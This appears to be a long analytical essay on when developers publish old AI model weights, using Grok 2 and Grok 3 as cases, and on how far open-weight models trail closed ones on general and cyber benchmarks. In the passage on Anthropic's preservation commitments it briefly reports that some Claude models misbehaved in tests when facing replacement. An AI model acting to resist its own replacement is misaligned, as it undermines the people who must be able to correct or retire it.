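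Raschka makes the best case for the research value of the Grok 2 release. The other models in his comparison had been open-weight from the start, and he suspected that OpenAI had built gpt-oss for the open-source community instead of publishing a copy of GPT-4. Grok 2 had been xAI's flagship and had paying customers, so its files gave outsiders "a rare look at a real production system, even if it is last year's". He could learn only the model's layout from them, such as the number of experts and the block that is always on. He found the layout "fairly standard overall".

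## How a developer decides when, and whether, to publish an old model

Musk first tied the release of each old Grok to the arrival of the next one. He later gave Grok 3 a rough date instead, and xAI missed it. A developer that intends to publish an old model can wait for a successor to ship, for a set time to pass, or for the model to pass a test of capability and risk. Software companies were using successor rules and fixed dates long before anyone applied them to AI. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024), in *Delayed Open Source Publication*, surveyed the practice for the Open Source Initiative. They looked at companies that offer a program under restrictive terms and later, by plan, publish its code under an open source licence. (Sentry, a software company that delays its own code in this way, helped to pay for the survey, though the authors say it did not influence them.)

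### Waiting for a successor

Under Musk's February 2025 formula, the launch of a new flagship triggers the release of the old one. Schoen and colleagues call this event-driven relicensing. They found that companies used it, sometimes loosely, in the early years of open source, but it now seems much less common than release after a fixed delay.

The developer controls the date because it decides when the successor is ready and what counts as one. Outsiders can see that a new model has launched, but they can't check a condition as vague as "fully out", as the wait for Grok-2 showed.

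If the successor is delayed, the old model stays closed for just as long. A company has the strongest reason to keep its old model closed when the new one is late, because the old one still earns money. The company can also call the new model a point release and argue that it doesn't count as a new generation.

A successor can also arrive early. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, a coding model, as a closed service in August 2026. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September and would not say whether it would open that model's weights. Read strictly, Musk's formula would have required Meta to publish the weights of version 1.2 after about a month. The faster a developer works, the shorter the wait under this rule, which is a problem for anyone who wants the delay to give defenders time to prepare.

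### Waiting for a date

The earliest notable case that Schoen and colleagues found is Ghostscript, a program that displays and prints PostScript files. From about 1998 its author, L. Peter Deutsch, released each new version under a licence that barred commercial redistribution. Once a version was about a year old, his company published it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. Deutsch was annoyed that makers of fax software were shipping Ghostscript with their products without paying.

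Ghostscript's users had to rely on the company to release each old version. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB wrote in 2016, makes the release automatic. According to SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1*, anyone may copy, change and redistribute the code, but they need extra permission to use it in production, meaning in a working business system. A company using the licence names a Change Date and an open source licence in advance. Each version switches to that open source licence on the Change Date or the fourth anniversary of its first public distribution, whichever comes first. Schoen and colleagues listed sixteen well-known projects that used the Business Source License. Thirteen had chosen a delay of three or four years, and fourteen had chosen to switch to Apache 2.0, the licence of Grok-1.

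A company that uses this licence chooses the conversion date, which anyone can read in the licence file, but it can't postpone that date for a version it has already distributed. Musk's "about 6 months" for publishing Grok 3 was a public pledge, like Deutsch's, and xAI still had to act on it.

An outside body can also hold the developer to a date. KDE, a free desktop for personal computers, relies on Qt, a toolkit for building windows and buttons that belonged to Trolltech. A KDE non-profit signed contracts that required Qt's owners to publish an open source version within 12 months of any proprietary release. If Trolltech substantially stopped developing Qt for more than a year, the non-profit could release it under a permissive licence. Neither safeguard was needed, because the owners generally did better than the contracts required. Musk made his Grok 3 promise in a post on X, which gives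 nobody an obvious right to the files.

A fixed date also has to apply to a fixed version. Materialize, a database company, has a program that moves its Change Date every day so that it is always four years away. Schoen and colleagues found other projects where they could not easily tell which version the terms covered. AI developers have the same problem when they update a hosted model between launches, which is why there is doubt about when the waiting period for Grok 2.5 began.

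The main weakness of setting a release date in advance is that the date doesn't depend on what the model can do. Mistral, a French developer, offered its flagship Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and set 27 October for releasing the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It then gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral had announced the date before it knew how capable the released model would be. The extra training benefited users, but a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in those weeks would have had to choose between keeping its promise and following its judgement.

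### Waiting for a test

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company first evaluated the model under its own Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta also gave the model more safety training before release. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, says this training was meant to make misuse harder once the model runs without Meta's guardrails.

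Meta wrote the framework, set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. It put detailed results in a model card but had not published its full evaluation report when it released the weights. Outsiders therefore could not examine all the evidence before the release, when it could still have changed the decision. Anyone with the hardware can now repeat the tests, which allows more scrutiny than a closed model gets, but only after the release.

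A test at least deals with the model's abilities, but it gives users no date to plan around. A model that fails may never be published, and a company that has lost interest in publishing can delay by continuing to test. Schoen and colleagues describe software companies that promised to publish their code once they had found funding, or a non-profit to maintain it, and observe that such promises don't always lead to publication.

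A condition for release is easier to trust when outsiders can track progress towards it. North Road, a maker of mapping software, promised to publish each part of a file-conversion tool exactly six months after sponsors had pledged a stated amount, and showed its progress towards each amount on its website. A condition based on a model's dangerous capabilities is much harder to track this way. Even if everyone agreed on what to measure, someone would have to decide which score was too high and whose measurement counted.

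A developer could combine the two approaches by promising to publish a model after a year unless it fails a test. Users would have a deadline, but the developer could still block publication, so the promise would be more credible if someone else judged the test. Musk did not include a test in either of his formulas.

### Where weights differ from code

Video games are the nearest software precedent for opening a product that no longer earns much. id Software, the maker of Doom and Quake, published the code of several generations of its older games. It released the code of Quake III Arena under the GPL in 2005, nearly six years after the game. Schoen and colleagues don't count such releases as a core example of delayed publication, because game studios usually didn't publicly commit to a schedule, even when they had a general intention to publish.

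The studios also tended to release the game's code without the graphics and sound. People who download Grok 2, by contrast, get a finished model but not the code and data used to produce it.

The Business Source License is harder for a model developer to copy than it looks. MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* stresses that the source code is always public, so the wait applies only to the right to use it commercially. A model developer that wanted the same arrangement would have to publish its weights at launch and hold back commercial permission. That might protect its sales from competitors who obey licences, but it would not delay criminals. To delay criminals, the developer has to withhold the weights themselves, and a date in a licence can't release weights that nobody else has. If MariaDB went out of business, its code would still become open source on schedule because thousands of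 people could already have a copy, whereas a bankrupt AI company's closed weights might be lost.

Programmers can also do more with old code than with old model weights. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, from an open source licence to the Business Source License. Critics of the change kept developing the last open version as OpenTofu, with corporate sponsors and the backing of the Linux Foundation. Someone who finds a fault in old code can often fix it and offer the same fix for the newest version. Nobody can merge a fine-tuned copy of Grok 2 into Grok 4 like that, and developing Grok 2 much further would require people to have their own training data and a lot of computing power.

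How quickly a product ages affects both when and whether to publish it. Schoen and colleagues saw some evidence that delaying open release helps a company most with fast-moving software, where customers will pay for the latest features. If a year-old version is good enough for the typical user, the delay brings in little extra revenue. Ghostscript's makers found that their delay hardly affected why companies bought licences, and in 2006 they dropped it, offering each new version under the GPL and a paid licence at the same time. Language models probably still improve quickly enough for a delay to protect sales, but that could change if last year's model became good enough for ordinary office work.

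Schoen and colleagues also suspect that the benefits of open source shrink as the delay grows, though they did not measure this. A developer that waits long enough to lose no customers may therefore publish a model that few people want. Grok 2, which has few users, fits that pattern.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

A flagship model loses much of its commercial value once its developer sells a better one, so publishing it costs little in lost sales. Most of the remaining value is in hosting, and Meta tried to keep some of that. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering API access to the model if it and its affiliates have gross revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Independent developers, researchers and young companies can use the model for free. Meta's licence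 also allows distillation into smaller models, unlike xAI's licence for Grok 2.

Old models are expensive to keep running. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. According to its *Model deprecations*, it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. If a developer publishes the weights, other companies can take on the cost of hosting. Seven API platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it, though nobody was hosting Grok 2. But a developer can save the money by switching the old model off, so hosting costs explain retirement much better than they explain publication.

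Reputation is a better explanation, and for some companies it is part of a political argument. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* recalls Mark Zuckerberg's argument that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. A company can get some of the credit before it publishes anything, as xAI did in February 2026 when it received friendly coverage for repeating its promise about Grok 3.

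Meta also gains a more practical benefit, because people who work with the weights learn its tools. Meta created PyTorch, a programming framework that many AI developers use, and added support for Muse Spark Open to the related tools for adapting models. Users' improvements may be useful to Meta, and it could recruit engineers who need less training, but its announcement did not mention hiring and the effect on recruitment would be hard to measure.

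On the other side, publishing weights reveals a model's design, as Raschka's reading of the Grok 2 files showed. This hurts the developer most when the successor is built on the same foundations. The PyTorch team wrote that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta gave outsiders a close relative of its newer model, without the later post-training. A developer that pre-trained the successor from scratch would reveal much less about it.

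How much rivals gain depends on how far behind the old model is. In Mistral's chart of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 6% and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scores 40%. Mistral made the chart to promote its own model, though the test is part of an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. On that evidence, a Chinese developer would learn little about coding agents from Meta's model. Wang said he expected developers in China to use it, and he considered foreign adoption a good result.

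Publication can also increase a developer's legal exposure. A copyright owner can test a downloaded model as often as they like to see whether it reproduces their work, and the developer can't add a filter to that copy. This may be why xAI's licence for Grok 2 ends for anyone who sues over copyright in the model. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but TechCentral.ie says this excludes models that pose a "systemic risk". Constantin's article places that limit where frontier models begin, so the developers with the most powerful models gain the least legal relief from publishing them.

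### What other developers have done

xAI published Grok-2 about a year after launching it. Three other developers that first offered a model as a service and then published its weights were much quicker.

| Model | First available | Weights published | Release delay | What the developer said about the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 106 days | Announced in February 2025 |
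| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 45 to 75 days | No date announced, but the model had to pass Meta's test |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026, as a preview | 29 October 2026 | 23 days | 27 October, announced with the preview |

Before launching ERNIE 4.5, the Chinese search company Baidu promised to open the model, and it published the weights on the promised day under Apache 2.0. It made the promise more than four months ahead, not much less than the six months Musk allowed for Grok 3. A company can evidently keep a dated promise made that far ahead when it has planned for it.

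Mistral was two days late in publishing the weights of Large 4. On 9 October Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that the company was presenting the model as open-weight while its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon". Large 4 was still Mistral's best model when the weights came out, so it was not a superseded flagship. Mistral sells to governments and companies that want to run AI on machines they control. Those customers need the current model's weights, so delaying publication by a generation would take away much of what Mistral offers them.

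Meta's practice is closer to xAI's. On 12 October it launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*), and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. According to TechCentral.ie, the newer system is Muse Wonder, which Meta intends to keep closed. Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This is somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta has not promised to publish the weights of each model it replaces.

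OpenAI has spoken favourably about publishing old models but has not adopted a rule for doing so. On 31 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled American developers with its own models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on Reddit. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) quotes him in its headline, but the fuller exchange in eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* is more guarded. Asked whether OpenAI would release some weights, Altman said that the company was discussing it, that some colleagues disagreed with him and that it was not the highest priority. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, added that OpenAI had done this "in the past with previous models" and was considering more, but had made no final decision.

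Six months later OpenAI published the gpt-oss models, which were new. A developer that trains a separate model for release can answer demands for openness, choose exactly what it discloses, and keep its old flagship private. This doesn't help people who want a particular old model, such as the users attached to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 flagship, who have asked for its weights.

Anthropic has promised to keep its old models' weights but not to publish them. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, researchers' need to compare old models with new ones, and safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced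 replacement. It also cited, most speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. Publishing the weights would directly serve the users and researchers, but Anthropic does not discuss this in its commitments.

Anthropic hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point, which it could do on its own servers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first case, Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available as an exception, partly because it was popular. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company has made no similar commitment for later models.

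A developer can't take back weights it has published, but if it preserves them privately, it can still publish them in ten years, when it will know more about the risks. Waiting requires the public to trust that the company will survive and keep the files. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the commentator thezvi, proposes that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it ceases to exist, and to hold them until they are safe to release.

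## How quickly other developers reach the same capability

However long a developer keeps a model's weights private, people can download an equally capable model once other developers' open-weight models catch up. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Their figures for models published in 2026 range from about two months to about eight, largely because they used different methods.

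### Averages over many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points, similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. When Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson repeated the analysis for Epoch AI in May 2026, they found an average lag of four months since the start of the year, or 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11).

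For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Edwards and Emberson took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had been no better. The time since that date was the day's gap. Because the scores are estimates, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open model. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

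*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) has the newest figures. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights came out. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so his selection shows no steady trend since 2024.

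After an open model is released, its gap behind the closed models that have passed it grows daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but by then it was 93 days behind. Raschka's figures therefore measure each model's gap on release day, when it is smallest, while Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks between releases.

Both methods look back from an open model to the point at which closed models moved beyond it. A release delay has to be compared with something slightly different, the open-model lag of one particular closed model. Suppose a company launches a closed model in January and a better one in May, and an open model slightly better than the January one appears in June. Looking back from June, open models are one month behind, but people who wanted to download a model as capable as the January one waited five months.

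By the scores published with Epoch AI's May analysis, downloadable models took more than eight months to match GPT-5, twice Epoch's average. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which has 150.0 points, on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, just missed that score with 149.9 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 on 20 April. The exact date is uncertain because the likely range for GPT-5's score is 146 to 158, so Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points, may already have matched it in January.

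The headline figure of 64 days is for Claude Fable 5.1. The same calculation for the older Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, also gives a longer wait. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, came out 148 days after it. Another open-weight model may have passed Fable 5 sooner, so the wait on that index was at most 148 days.

The measured gap between models also depends on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to judge all historical models by a single set of benchmarks, because "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Once most leading models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish them. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time. After a recent change, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest public model,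 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese models had lost ground on the added tests, one of which tracks how often a model makes things up.

### Public tests and private ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with American ones. Since the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, its results roughly measure how far open models lag. A CAISI assessment published by its parent agency, NIST, found that DeepSeek trailed the best American models, and in November 2025 CAISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking.

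CAISI (2026) then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(a − d), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted a and d to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times those of V4 Pro.

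CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, but the scores that DeepSeek reported put it level with models only two months old. DeepSeek's technical report said V4 Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months, though, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

The difference shows up clearly in two of CAISI's software tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, V4 Pro solved 74%, against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, models have to rewrite a working program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

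Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found the same pattern across Chinese models before GLM-5.2 came out. They were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. Edwards and Emberson gave the same reason for thinking their own four-month estimate was too short.

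Private testing can also exaggerate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that also found almost a factor of two between public and private tests, notes that testers who want to keep their questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run the model through another company, which may serve a degraded copy. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the weights on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. The eight-month gap is therefore hard to dismiss as a fault in the setup.

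CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag, six months, for a newer model. It found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Z.ai, by contrast, claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, below V4 Pro, though the margin of error is wider than the difference. Its improvement over V4 Pro came from other tests.

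Some skills may spread more slowly than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

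The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and because a model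 may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

AISI warned against drawing inferences about other capabilities from these results. It also said the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April 2026 from GPT-5.5 and from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber ability, which supports the four-month figure for GLM-5.2.

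Later evidence suggests that open models have not followed those jumps quickly. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

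The institutes did not convert this into months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did so for GLM-5.3, a newer open model, using a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. Its estimate of six to seven months is longer than the four months AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the tests differ too much to show that the gap widened.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Basis | Lag |
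|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many tests | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Many tests | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Several fields, one private test | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
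| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Many tests | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Many tests | 175 days at release |

Other estimates fall within this range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relying on outside data, gave four to eight months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate of about four months that Mozilla published in September 2026.

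### Why catching up costs less

Most developers of open-weight models spend far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can still catch up because the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly.

Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which get the same result with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to predict text to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. Chips also improve, so a dollar buys more computation.

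Published methods also save followers money by sparing them failed experiments. OpenAI began selling its first reasoning model in late 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with a paper describing its method, which other developers could then copy. Open weights help further because anyone can inspect the model's design and, if the licence allows, start from the finished model.

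The effect of these savings on the lag can be written as a formula. Suppose the leader spends B times as much as a follower on training a model, and the cost of reaching that model's capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t. The follower can afford the capability when that equals B, so g^t = B, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(B) / ln(g)

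Estimates of g differ widely. The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues. In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave estimates of 16 and 60.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Whose estimate | Lag if the leader spent 10 times as much | Lag if it spent 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
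| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lower figure | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team, higher figure | 7 months | 13 months |

Because of the logarithm, a leader that multiplies its spending by ten a second time only doubles its lead. The formula is also too sensitive to g, given how uncertain g is. With Ho and colleagues' figure for g, it predicts lags much longer than any measured recently.

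Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a ratio of 6.8. CAISI judged the two models about equally capable, and V4 Pro came out 260 days after GPT-5. With these numbers, the formula gives a g of about 15, close to MIRI's lower figure. This is weak support for that figure because Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

Grok 4 doesn't fit the formula. Epoch's estimate for it, also speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times as much as for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published 202 days after Grok 4's launch, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. For the formula to explain that, g would have to be about 3,000. It is much more likely that xAI used far more computation than the capability required, which the formula doesn't account for, or that the estimate is wrong.

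The formula leaves out what a developer spends on staff, data and many smaller experiments before its final training run, as well as the time the run takes. It assumes that the follower already knows the best current methods, starts work immediately and then publishes its weights. It also leaves out the possibility that the follower learns directly from the leader's model.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

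Distillation lets a follower do this without ever seeing the leader's weights. The follower sends a large number of questions to the stronger model through its API, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the follower can train on that too. The follower still needs a good base model, but it saves much of the cost of post-training, because the leader has already done the work of getting a model to produce good answers. (The same technique can improve an old open model with a newer one's outputs.)

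At the OpenAI trial in Oakland in 2026, Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. His admission is useful evidence because it went against his own interest and concerns a well-funded American company. It also conflicts with the ban on distillation in xAI's own licence for Grok 2.

In 2026 American laboratories complained publicly that rivals, mostly Chinese developers, were copying their models through distillation, and the White House took their side. On 23 April, the day before DeepSeek released V4, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, AI Central reported. In October Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences. According to Tom's Hardware, many people attribute Chinese laboratories' large gains to distillation, though several leading Chinese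 laboratories dispute this.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed, because a model that resembles its rivals may have learned from their outputs, from the same published papers or from the same public tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at turning software flaws into working attacks. This is plausible because closed models block many hacking requests from ordinary customers, so a developer that relied on their answers could easily collect ordinary coding examples but would get few good examples of attacks. However, this explanation is an inference from one model's pattern of scores.

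Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation, because another developer can train its model on the answers sold through the API. Competitors can therefore start distilling as soon as API access opens, even if the developer delays releasing the weights, as xAI did for a year with Grok 2. The developer can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts, capping requests or hiding the model's reasoning.

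### What could lengthen the lag

The open-model lag could grow if the leaders increased their spending faster than everyone else. If B rose from 10 to 100 while g stayed at 16, the formula's lag would rise from ten months to twenty. Chinese developers also have difficulty buying as much computing power as they can afford. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips, but each accelerator in Huawei's coming generation has 144 GB of memory, half as much as Nvidia's Rubin.

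Tom's Hardware estimates that these limits, together with tighter defences against distillation, could widen the gap to nine months. That is a guess, and part of the evidence offered for a widening gap is Barry's figure of six to seven months, which covers only cybersecurity. Raschka's December figures put the best open-weight model about three months behind and do not yet show the gap widening.

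Restrictions on API access could slow followers more directly, because they can't distil a model without querying it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly forty selected partners in April 2026, although AI Central reports that an unauthorised group gained access with a contractor's credentials. In June the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. Most measurements also leave out models that developers never sell. Edwards and Emberson give this as another reason their figure may be too low, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

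Followers might be faster than these obstacles imply. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, replied that it "won't take that long". The best public model at the time was Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed its score on the Progress Index on 4 November. Tang was right on that measure, though private tests might give a different result.

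A company that catches up may also decide not to publish. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API. Withholding weights becomes more tempting as open models become commercially useful. Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune, so giving away their weights means giving up more potential revenue. Other companies, including Amazon, have moved towards publishing. But Raschka found that on 3 December the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, compared with 93 days for the best Chinese one, so the lag would probably grow considerably if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work.

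## Whether each release gave the public a capability it lacked

Each of xAI's releases gave the public a new capability only if the delay before xAI published the model's weights was shorter than the time open models took to match it.

### The test

Let D be the number of days from a model's launch to the release of its weights, and L the number of days from that launch until another open model matches it. If D is smaller than L, the release gives the public the capability L − D days sooner. If D is larger, the release adds no general capability, because the public has already had it for D − L days.

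Both periods start when the model launches, so D − L is the time from the first open-weight match to the publication of the model's own weights. The result depends only on those two publication dates and a fair score for the model, not on the launch date. This helps with Grok 2, because outsiders can't tell exactly when the published version went into service.

L is shorter for a developer that trails the leaders. Suppose a rival reached the same capability b days before the developer launched its model, and open-weight models reached it G days after the rival did. Then L = G − b. If the developer's model leads the field on launch day, b = 0 and L = G. If b is larger than G, L is negative, and people could download a model with that capability before the developer launched its own.

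Epoch AI gives Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 the same score, 147.10. OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, and xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Kimi K2.5 became the first open-weight model to pass that score on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's launch but only 202 days after Grok 4's.

The scores come from the June 2026 edition of Epoch's index, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Each score has a likely range several points wide, so a half-point lead may not mean that a model is better. Each Grok model therefore has two dates. The first match is the earliest open-weight model with a score at least as high. The first clear match is the earliest one whose whole likely range lies above Grok's. Epoch has not scored every open-weight model, and an unscored one may have matched Grok sooner, which would make L shorter still.

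### Grok-1

Epoch has no score for Grok-1, so the test can't produce a result for it. But one can still work out the result for any score Grok-1 might have had.

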